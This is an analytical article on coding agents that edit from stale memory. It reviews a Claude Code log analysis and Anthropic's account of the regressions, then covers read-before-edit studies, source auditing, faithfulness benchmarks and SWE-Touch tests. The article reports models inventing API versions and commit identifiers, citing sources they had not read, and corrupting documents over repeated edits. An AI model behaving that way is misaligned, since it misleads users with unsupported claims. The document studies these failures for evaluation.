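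The logs seem to have come from a colleague. The same text is on the GitHub account of an engineer, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude produced it from his data. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects, between 30 January and 1 April 2026. The main figures are these, with a last column worked out from the two before it:

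| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Unread edits | Share of all edits | Implied number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 72 | 6.2% | about 1,160 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 3,476 | 24.2% | about 14,400 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 5,028 | 33.7% | about 14,900 |

The press reported these figures correctly. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and a third of the edits in the last period were made without first reading the file. The analysis also gives reads and edits as percentages of all tool calls, and dividing the read percentage by the edit percentage gives the same ratios to within rounding. A broader ratio of research to changes, which apparently includes searches and whole-file rewrites, fell from 8.7 to 2.8, so a switch from opening files to searching them probably doesn't explain the drop in reads per edit.

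According to the analysis, when Claude edited without reading, it inserted new declarations between a comment and the function it described because it didn't know where the comment ended. It also duplicated logic from elsewhere in the file. The analysis gives no count of these errors, so we don't know how many of the unread edits were wrong.

The baseline covers only two weeks and about 1,160 edits, less than a tenth of the number in either later period. A weekly table gives 21.8 reads per edit for the week of 26 January, but that value comes from three days because the data began on the 30th. The next two weeks had 6.3 and 5.2 reads per edit. Compared with those weeks, the later fall looks a little smaller but still large. Earlier logs might have shown what was normal, but benvanik no longer had them.

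The analysis also defines an unread edit loosely, as an edit to a file that the model "had not read in its recent tool history", without giving the length of that history. If a script looks back over only the last few dozen calls, a file read two hours earlier counts as unread, and the share of unread edits rises as sessions get longer even if the agent's habits stay the same.

Reads per edit dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, before Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users on 5 March. This timing doesn't fit the analysis's opening claim that the decline "correlates precisely" with the start of hiding. The hidden share passed half of all reasoning blocks on 8 March and reached 100% by 12 March. Reads per edit fell from 3.2 in late February to 1.7 in mid-March and 1.6 in the week of 30 March.

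A few slips suggest that nobody checked the analysis closely. It labels 1.7 as the lowest value, although 1.6 appears two rows below. It lists five categories of premature stopping and similar behaviour whose counts add up to 149, but gives the total as 173. Its figures for edits imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks, but it counts only about 1,600 requests to the model in all of January and February. That would mean at least ten tool calls per request, so one of those records is presumably incomplete. These problems don't overturn the fall in reads per edit, but they are a reason to trust its direction more than the exact figures.

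### Anthropic's replies

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the issue and posted the same reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that the change only hid the reasoning from the display and didn't affect the reasoning itself or how much of it the model was allowed. The stored logs no longer contained the raw reasoning, and he thought this had probably skewed the analysis.

That objection applies to the estimate of reasoning length, but not to reads per edit, which is calculated from the tool calls. benvanik estimates that the model's median reasoning length had fallen by 67% by late February, from about 2,200 characters to 720. The estimate uses the length of a signature field stored with each reasoning block, which correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971) wherever both were available. The hiding might have distorted this estimate from March onwards.

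Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason. On 3 March, the default effort for that model was lowered to medium. Cherny suggested setting it to high. A commenter in his Hacker News thread, who said he had written the analysis, replied that he had already set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If he used those settings throughout, neither change explains his logs, but he didn't say when he started using them.

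Another participant sent Cherny five transcripts of bad sessions, all run at high effort. Cherny read them and wrote that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The model had invented a version number for Stripe's API, part of a commit identifier, and a list of software packages. An agent can look up all of these, so they are plausible examples of a model answering from recall when it should have opened a source. Cherny recommended turning adaptive thinking off while his team investigated.

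One user chose the five transcripts because they were bad, so they can't establish a rule. The same user turned off adaptive thinking, soon posted new sessions with similar faults, and concluded that the setting wasn't the answer, though another user reported a large improvement. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary on the affair, treats the turns without reasoning as the worst cases in Laurenzo's data. But those turns came from someone else's sessions, as the thread shows, so nobody has publicly tested whether unread edits in the original logs are more common in turns without reasoning.

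On 23 April Anthropic published its own account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
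| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug is the most relevant to writing from recall. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context, so the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, because resending it would then cost more. Instead, the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn from then on. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a tool call, even the reasoning from the current piece of work was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of its decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

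The instruction to keep replies short limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's tests before release showed no harm, but a broader set afterwards included one on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse.

Anthropic confirms that changes to the harness and its settings made Claude Code worse, and that users noticed before the company could reproduce the problem. Its account doesn't mention reads per edit or unread edits. The three changes it describes also don't explain most of the drop, because they all came after the sharp fall in mid-February. Only the lower default effort was in force between 8 and 23 March, when the ratio was 2.0. Adaptive thinking was introduced at about the time of the fall, but it isn't one of the three causes.

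### Other explanations for the fall

The workload in those logs also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one codebase. In early March he moved to between five and more than ten at a time, across ten projects. The implied number of edits per day rose from about 80 to about 620 between the two periods, while the ratio was falling. A quarter of the requests to the model in March came from subagents. If subagents did the reading and the main agents did the editing, a script that treats each log separately would report fewer reads per edit and more unread edits, even if the work was done just as carefully.

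The model probably changed too, since Opus 4.6 came out during the baseline period. In *Claude Code EAP Report*, Christie (2026) compared it with Opus 4.5 over 2,837 of his own tasks and found that Opus 4.6 averaged 12.9 tool calls per task, up from 8.9. His data come from one user and don't isolate reads, but they show how much an upgrade can shift the raw counts. Of the 529 statistical comparisons Christie ran, 21 remained significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons. The analysis in the issue tracks dozens of quantities, down to how often the user typed "please", without making that correction.

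Claude Opus 4.6, the model under study, also wrote the analysis, using logs that a dissatisfied user had given it, and ended with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". It could choose which measures to report and where to divide the periods. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but those are impressions, presented without a second set of logs.

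The fall in reads per edit is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in how the agents worked. The logs aren't enough to tell whether the cause was adaptive thinking, the new model, the larger workload or some combination. Separating these causes would require running the same tasks on the same code and changing one setting at a time.

### Whether reading first predicts success

A low ratio matters only if agents that read before editing do better work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) is the largest relevant comparison. It analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each step was labelled based on the action and its result, so the labels distinguish, for example, reading a whole file from reading a chosen part, and an edit that worked from one that caused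 a syntax error.

Harder tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so a simple comparison of successes with failures can mislead. Because almost every agent had attempted every task, Mehtiyev and Assunção could compare each agent's successes with its own failures, and also compare the agents that solved a given task with those that failed it. Longer runs seemed to go with failure, but among agents attempting the same task, longer runs went with success. Agents that gathered context before editing and did more testing succeeded more often, and this result varied less between the two comparisons.

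Two agents took almost the same number of steps on a one-line bug in the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet looked through the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task in 37 steps. GPT-4 found the right file, edited it repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors and failed after 36 steps without running the project's tests.

This is good evidence that reading first is associated with success, but weaker evidence that it causes success. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that these habits depended on the agent and hardly changed with the task, and that the language model was the main influence on both behaviour and results. A stronger model may read first and also write better code without the reading making the code better. GPT-4 might have failed on the Django bug however much it had read. The study only observed what agents did. An experiment that made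 one model read more or less on the same tasks would show whether reading causes success.

Reading the right file isn't enough to solve a task. Twelve tasks needed only a small change to a single file, yet no agent solved any of them. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to gaps in the models' understanding of how the parts of the software work together.

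Oderinwale also found proportionally more browsing in successful runs, across ten agents. Predicting a single run's result from its log was much harder. The best method, which found the most similar earlier run and assumed the same outcome, reached an F1 score of 0.347, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for random choice.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) relates success to the number of files an agent accessed for each file in its final patch, and warns that such associations don't predict individual outcomes. For example, even if 80% of successful runs opened at least three files for every one they changed, the same may be true of 80% of failed runs, in which case knowing that a run met that ratio wouldn't help predict whether it succeeded.

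How clean the code is affects how often an agent goes back to a file. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on 33 tasks in cleaner and less clean versions of the same projects. Return visits to files differed by 33.8% between the versions, while the share of tasks solved differed by less than one percentage point. If a team moves its agent to a tidier project, rereading may therefore change by about a third with little change in the share of tasks solved.

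### Setting a threshold from one's own sessions

There is no universal number of reads per edit below which a session becomes dangerous. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 runs and reports that agents with nearly the same success rate can work in consistently different ways, depending on the model, the harness and the effort setting. In Oderinwale's data, moves from one read directly to another made up 60% of Claude 4's transitions between actions, five times the rate expected by chance. A threshold based on that model's logs would constantly flag a model that habitually reads less.

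A team can instead start from its own sessions whose output somebody has checked and accepted. These sessions should share a model, harness version, effort setting and kind of work. Computing the measures for each session separately is better than pooling all the calls. For example, if nine short sessions have 12 reads and 2 edits each, and one long session has 50 reads and 100 edits, the typical session has a ratio of 6.0, but the pooled ratio is 158 / 118, or about 1.3, because the long session supplies most of the edits. The ratios in Laurenzo's issue appear to be pooled, so a few very long sessions in March could have lowered them.

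To set a limit on the count per source, the team can record the highest count each accepted session reached for any source it later used. Suppose there are 60 such sessions and 57 of them never exceeded 14 writes. A limit of 14 would then flag about 5% of good sessions. If the team runs 200 sessions in a week and 10 contain an error from a stale read, the limit might catch 6 of those, along with 9 or 10 of the 190 good sessions. The team would have about 15 sessions to check, and roughly two in five would contain a real error. The numbers are invented, but they show how even a sensible limit can produce more false alarms than correct flags when errors are rare.

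The number of writes since a source changed needs no baseline for the agent, because even one write that uses the source after the change justifies opening the file. Where timestamps or a version history exist, this count should come first. The limit of 14 can cover sources whose changes nobody recorded.

Every update to the model or the harness makes the baseline less reliable, so the team should keep its logs and store the model, version and effort setting with each one. Claude Code deletes old logs by default, and in Laurenzo's issue users are advised to extend the retention period to a year. Rerunning a small fixed set of tasks after each update also helps. If reads per edit falls on those tasks too, the update is probably the cause, and if it falls only in daily work, the work has probably changed. A drop on the fixed tasks can warn a team before the vendor explains the problem. Rajesh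 Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, pointed out to LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first of its three changes.

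## Checking finished text against its sources

Read and write counts can show which passages an agent probably wrote from recall, but not whether those passages are wrong. That requires comparing the text with its sources. Checking one claim at a time is safest, because a paragraph with one false figure among nine correct ones can still read well.

### The audit

An auditor needs the finished text, the current sources and the session log. The auditor first splits the text into claims that can each be true or false independently. "Orders over 50 ship free and arrive within three days" contains two claims, which may rest on different files. Headings, transitions and advice need no source, so the auditor can skip them. The method in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in systems of several research agents, automates this filtering by asking a language model whether each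 sentence needs a citation.

For each remaining claim, the auditor finds the passage it should rest on, copies it next to the claim, and gives the claim one of three marks:

- Supported: the passage says the same thing, with the same scope and conditions.
- Contradicted: the passage says something incompatible.
- Absent: none of the sources says anything about it.

Many of the borderline claims differ from the source in scope. A policy that allows 30 days for returning clothing doesn't support the claim that customers can return any item within 30 days, even though the figure is correct. A claim marked absent may still be true, but the reader has no way to check it.

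Finding the passage that supports each claim is slow. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates took about ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. At that pace, a manual with 400 claims would take more than thirty hours. The agent can save much of this time by recording the passage behind each claim as it writes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should do this for every key claim, since a log of actions doesn't show which evidence supports which sentence.

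The auditor then looks for the origin of each error, starting with the earlier reads in the log. If one of them matches the claim, the agent used an older version. If none does, the auditor searches the summaries, notes and subagent reports. If the claim matches only something there, it came from a faulty summary. If it matches nothing in the log, the model either misremembered it or filled it in from training knowledge, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If the wrong value appears elsewhere in the same file, the model probably copied the wrong line. If it is the usual default of a public product, it more likely came from training.

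Sometimes an outdated claim matches both an old read of the source and a summary written from that read. The error originated because the source changed after the read, but someone should correct the summary too, or the agent may repeat the error.

### Twenty claims from a help page

Suppose an agent writes a customer help page for the online shop from three sources: a settings file, a returns policy and the carrier's terms. It reads the policy and the terms early, and the harness later compacts that part of the session into a summary. The agent then reads the settings. Before it writes the page, somebody lowers the free-shipping threshold from 100 to 50 and raises the shipping fee from 5 to 6.

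The page contains 20 claims that need a source. The auditor marks 14 as supported, 5 as contradicted and 1 as absent, so the error rate is 6 / 20, or 30%. Counting only contradictions would give 25%, so an audit should state which rate it reports. These are the six errors:

| Claim on the help page | Current source | Session log | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of 100 or more ship free | Settings: 50 | The agent's read of the settings has 100 | Older version |
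| An order of 60 pays for shipping | Settings: 50 | The same read has 100 | Older version |
| Shipping costs 5 | Settings: 6 | The same read has 5 | Older version |
| Customers can return any item within 30 days | Policy: 30 days, but 14 for electronics | The read of the policy has both periods, the summary only 30 days | Summary |
| Refunds take 5 working days | Policy: 10 working days | The read has 10, the summary doesn't mention refunds | No match |
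| The carrier delivers on Saturdays | Terms: no mention | No mention | No match |

Reopening the settings file just before writing would have prevented the first three errors. A harness that compares file timestamps could have prompted the agent to reopen it. The auditor should also check any other page the agent wrote after the settings changed, since it may contain the same old values.

A timestamp comparison would not have caught the other three errors, because nobody changed the policy or the terms. The summary of the policy lost the exception for electronics, so fixing the return period means reopening the policy and correcting the summary. The refund time also needs a fresh read, because after compaction the agent had no text on refunds when it wrote the sentence. Rereading can't supply a source for Saturday delivery, so someone has to ask the carrier or delete the claim.

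Checking 20 claims can show what kinds of error a session produces, but 20 is too few to measure how often they occur. If these 20 were a random sample from a long manual, the manual's true error rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, at 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 claims. Even that number assumes that errors occur independently, and here one outdated read caused three of them.

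The audit also can't find omissions. If somebody adds a rule to the policy that customers must pay for return postage, a page that never mentions postage still passes, because every claim on it is supported. To find omissions, the auditor has to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the text.

### Faithfulness to a document the model has just received

Several benchmarks measure how often a model misstates a source when the complete, up-to-date text is in its context. These errors can't come from stale reads, so the results give an idea of how much error would remain if an agent reread everything.

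*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that document. The requests cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and avoid mathematics and demanding reasoning. According to a survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first edition had 1,719 examples and used three language models as judges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%.

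The second edition has the same prompts but new judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these scores, among others:

| Model | Answers judged faithful to the document |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

The best score fell by nine points although the models were newer, so the new judges are probably stricter. Newer models weren't always more faithful. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 13 points higher on a separate test of factual knowledge that provided no document.

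The benchmark requires the whole answer to be faithful, so one unsupported claim can make it fail. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the claims are wrong. If every answer contained 20 claims and each had an independent 98.5% chance of being right, about 74% of the answers would pass (0.985²⁰). In the help page above, 30% of the claims were wrong, and a page like it would almost never pass.

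The software company Vectara asks models to summarize articles and uses its own detection model to score each summary between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning that the summary contains something the article doesn't support. According to DEV.co, the test uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. CodingFleet's copy of the May 2026 leaderboard lists hallucination rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that even recent models add something unsupported to roughly one summary in ten.

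Both benchmarks test single answers, so a model that scores well on them could still do badly in a long session. In these tests, the model receives one document and writes once, with no earlier versions of the document in its context, no summaries in place of the source, and no earlier mistakes of its own to repeat.

### Real citations that don't support the sentence

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Someone checking the text can find a missing source by following the link, but has to read the source to find an unsupported claim.

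Fan and colleagues give an example of a model describing SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the model had its details right, but the paper requires answers that should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. In every subject except programming, the tested model must cite sources, and a judge model looks them up and checks a sample of up to five claims per answer. A claim fails if either the reference or the content is wrong. In programming, an answer fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

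Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 38.2% with web search and 53.8% without it. The averages combine failed claims in three subjects with failed answers in the fourth, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating an error rate.

Search mostly solved the problem of missing sources. On questions about research papers, it reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had content that the cited source didn't support, as did 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to papers that exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The models cited these papers without having read their full text.

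Failure rates rose over the three turns in the subjects with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own earlier mistakes. The rate fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. Three turns are too few to predict failure rates in sessions with hundreds of turns.

Deep-research agents search the web at length and write reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an evaluation that checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These agents did much better than the models in HalluHard, but HalluHard's questions target obscure details, which probably explains more of the gap than differences between the systems do.

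When several agents produce a report together, a faulty claim may enter well before the final text is written. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audits finished answers and their citations, whereas *Who is the Agent to Blame?* also examines what the individual agents write along the way. It samples about 200 sentences per agent across three open-source systems and 20 research questions, and calculates a mistake rate for each agent. If the agent that summarises web pages makes most of the mistakes, a stricter final editor won't fix the problem unless it opens the pages itself.

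### Damage to a document over many edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied much longer runs, in which a model repeatedly edits the same document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model doesn't need.

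The researchers used edits that can be undone, because writing a correct answer for every edited document would have been far too much work. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger. The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each round trip.

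They wrote a program for each field that compares the meaning of two documents and ignores formatting. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. These are the average scores for six of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
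| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Every model damaged the documents. The three best lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A short test would have missed some large differences, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

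The damage varied greatly between fields. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved nearly everything, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. An agent that rarely damages code may therefore be more likely to damage a contract or a manual.

Loss grew with the number of edits. When the researchers extended some runs to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%. The loss slowed, but none of the four models they tested levelled off. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated one kind of edit for all ten round trips, but 67% when it switched between kinds. A session with many different tasks may therefore be riskier than an equally long one that repeats the same task.

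The problem was worse with longer documents, and the gap grew over the run. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of 10,000. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. Removing the unneeded material raised the final scores of four GPT models by about 3 to 8 points.

The average scores decline smoothly, but in single runs most of the loss came from a few round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points at once. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. Between failures, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Comparing the document with its previous version after every edit is therefore more useful than a single check at the end, because it shows which edit did the damage while someone can still undo it.

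Checking a file's length misses much of this damage. Weak models mainly deleted content, but deletions accounted for only 22 to 27% of the loss in the Claude 4.6 models. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

### Whether tools helped

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without them. The whole gap appeared in the first round trip, and after that its score fell slightly less with tools than without.

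The models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and used two to five times as many input tokens, which may have made it harder for them to keep track of the content. They also usually rewrote whole files. GPT-4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code, and GPT-5.4 made 45%. A command that replaces one line can't corrupt the rest of the file, but the models had few chances to use such commands because the researchers left out anything that a short program could do alone.

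Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds that their harness was deliberately simple and doesn't represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with checks between steps. Models newer than those tested, such as GPT-6 Astra, may also do considerably better, since GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high as the study's version of GPT-4o, which came out 16 months earlier.

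These experiments measure the loss from rewriting text that the model has just received, not recall in the sense of the earlier sections. Every edit took place in a new session with the current document in the context, so the model had no stale reads and no long history to misremember. Laban and colleagues expect that spreading instructions over a longer conversation would make the loss worse, but they did not test this.

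Rereading a document can't repair an error that an earlier edit introduced into it. If the fifth edit changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, a read before the sixth edit returns 800 g. An auditor who compares a later text with the current file will also mark 800 g as supported. The audit therefore needs a copy of the document from before the agent first edited it. Most software projects keep old versions automatically, but for other documents someone usually has to save the original.

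### When a model does the checking

Checking by hand is slow, so most large audits use a language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with the two postgraduates on the roughly 120 claims. It agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of judgements about content, close to the 92.5% of content judgements on which the two people agreed with each other. An older method that reads only the short extracts in search results reached 81.8%.

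A judge with 88% agreement can overstate the error rate of a mostly correct text. Suppose a manual has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and the judge is right 88% of the time about both correct and wrong claims. It flags 44 of the wrong claims and 114 of the correct ones, for an apparent error rate of 15.8% when the true rate is 5%. Only 28% of the flagged claims are wrong.

An auditor who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the total:

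true error rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here *m* is the share of all claims that the judge flags, *s* is the share of wrong claims it flags, and *f* is the share of correct claims it flags. With the figures above, the estimated share of wrong claims is (0.158 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12), or 5%. Estimating *s* and *f* requires checking some claims by hand, including some that the judge passed. The correction improves the estimate of the overall error rate but doesn't show which flags are false.

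Judges do worse when they rate a whole document at once. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well an edited document preserved the original. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from their specialised programs (1 would mean identical ordering). Among pairs of similar length, the correlation dropped to 0.47. GPT-5.4 tended to rate too generously, because a document with a few serious errors looks much like the original. For ledgers, tables and settings files, a program that compares the entries is cheaper and misses fewer errors.

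The detection models behind leaderboards have limits too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's original leaderboard and a second method that Tamber, Bao and colleagues developed because of those limits. In the second method, the judge model receives examples of errors that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. It agrees better with human judgement, but somebody has to mark the examples first.

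Claims that combine several sources are hard for any judge to check. "A customer who returns an order of 60 pays no postage in either direction" depends on the free-shipping threshold in the settings and the postage rule in the returns policy. A judge given only one of these files may mark the correct claim absent. Fan and colleagues give their judge about 1,500 words of selected evidence, which could easily leave out one of the two. They stopped checking claims separately for programming answers because a function defined elsewhere in the same answer looked as if it didn't exist. An auditor can split a claim that combines sources into its premises, find a passage for each, and then check that the conclusion follows.

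Asking the writing model to review its own text is a poor substitute for these checks. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of revision on a set of exam-style questions. The gain was small, and almost all of it came in the first round. Adding a second model didn't lead to lasting improvement either, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. The experiment used short answers, but a review of a long document has the same weakness if the reviewer never opens the sources. A model reviewing the help page with the old settings still in its context would find 100 in those settings and confirm the wrong threshold.

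## Testing whether an agent notices a changed file

Logs and audits reveal a stale read only after the agent has made it. A tester can also try to cause one by changing a file after the agent has read it, then check whether the agent reopens the file before relying on what it read.

Users often change code while an agent is working on it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the released data and found changes by the user in 59.0% of sessions. That fits *SWE-chat*'s finding that agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions. However, the 59.0% includes changes to files that the agent never opened or never used again, so user changes presumably made an agent's read stale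 in a smaller share of sessions.

### Building the test

In the online shop example, a tester asks an agent to describe the shop's settings, which makes it read the settings file. A script then lowers the free-shipping threshold from 100 to 50, and the tester asks the agent to answer a customer whose order comes to 60. The order has to fall between the two thresholds, or the answer would be the same under both.

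The script records when it made the change, and the tester searches the log for a later read that covers the changed line. Together with the answer, this gives four possible outcomes:

| | Answer fits the current file | Answer fits the old file |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reread the line before answering | It found the change and used it | It saw the change but didn't use it |
| Agent did not reread the line | It guessed, or learned of the change another way | Stale-read failure |

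The tester also needs runs in which the file doesn't change. Suppose the agent rereads the settings in 30 of 40 runs with the change and in 29 of 40 without it. Then it is rereading out of habit, not because it detected the change, though the habit still protects it from using stale settings. The tester should turn off the harness's notices about changed files when testing the model alone and leave them on when testing the whole product.

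The Concord experiment followed this pattern with facts in documents. SWE-Touch (Tan et al., August 2026) is a benchmark that changes code while an agent is repairing it.

### Conflicting edits in SWE-Touch

SWE-Touch's main experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the agent a codebase and a bug report, and tests check whether the repair works. Tan and colleagues located the code that mattered for each task by having three models attempt it, then looking for lines that all three had edited or, if there were none, lines that all three had read. A separate agent running on GPT-5.5 then wrote a small, plausible change near those lines, based on a mistaken idea of what the code should do. These conflicting edits changed seven lines on average.

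For example, one bug in Django makes a migration save a record to the default database instead of the correct one. The correct fix specifies that database in the save command. The conflicting edit makes the function stop early whenever the database isn't the default, so the save command never runs in the situation the bug report describes.

Tan and colleagues checked each edit by running the tests on three versions of the code. The tests had to pass with the correct repair alone, fail with the conflicting edit alone, and fail with both. The last condition means an agent can't succeed by ignoring the edit and adding the usual repair. Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three conditions. In another 42, the edit changed the code so much that the correct repair no longer fit. The remaining 8 had no usable edit, so the agent received only a message. Tan and colleagues kept all 200 tasks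 in the results.

When the agent ran a command that read or changed the chosen lines, the harness inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who claimed to have made it. It did this up to three times per run, putting the edit back if the agent had removed it. GPT-4o wrote the messages as a user who believed the edit was right. In the first message, the user was friendly and asked the agent to build on the edit. In the third, the user insisted that the agent stop undoing it. In 6.4% of runs the edit never changed the code, for instance because the agent didn't reach those lines.

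Nine models attempted the tasks three times with the edits and three times without. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
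| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

With the edits, scores fell by 7.7 points on average. Below the top two models, scores without edits did not predict scores with them well. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth, while Qwen 3.7 Max, which had scored about a point lower without edits, lost only a third as many points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost little, partly because it encountered fewer edits. It often restored the file from version control and rewrote the lines, after which the harness could no longer insert the edit.

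Some of the lost tasks would probably have been lost anyway. If a task counts as solved when a model solves it in most of its runs, the nine models lost a total of 215 tasks that they had solved alone, but also gained 71 that they had not. The gains suggest that a fair number of results change by chance between sets of runs.

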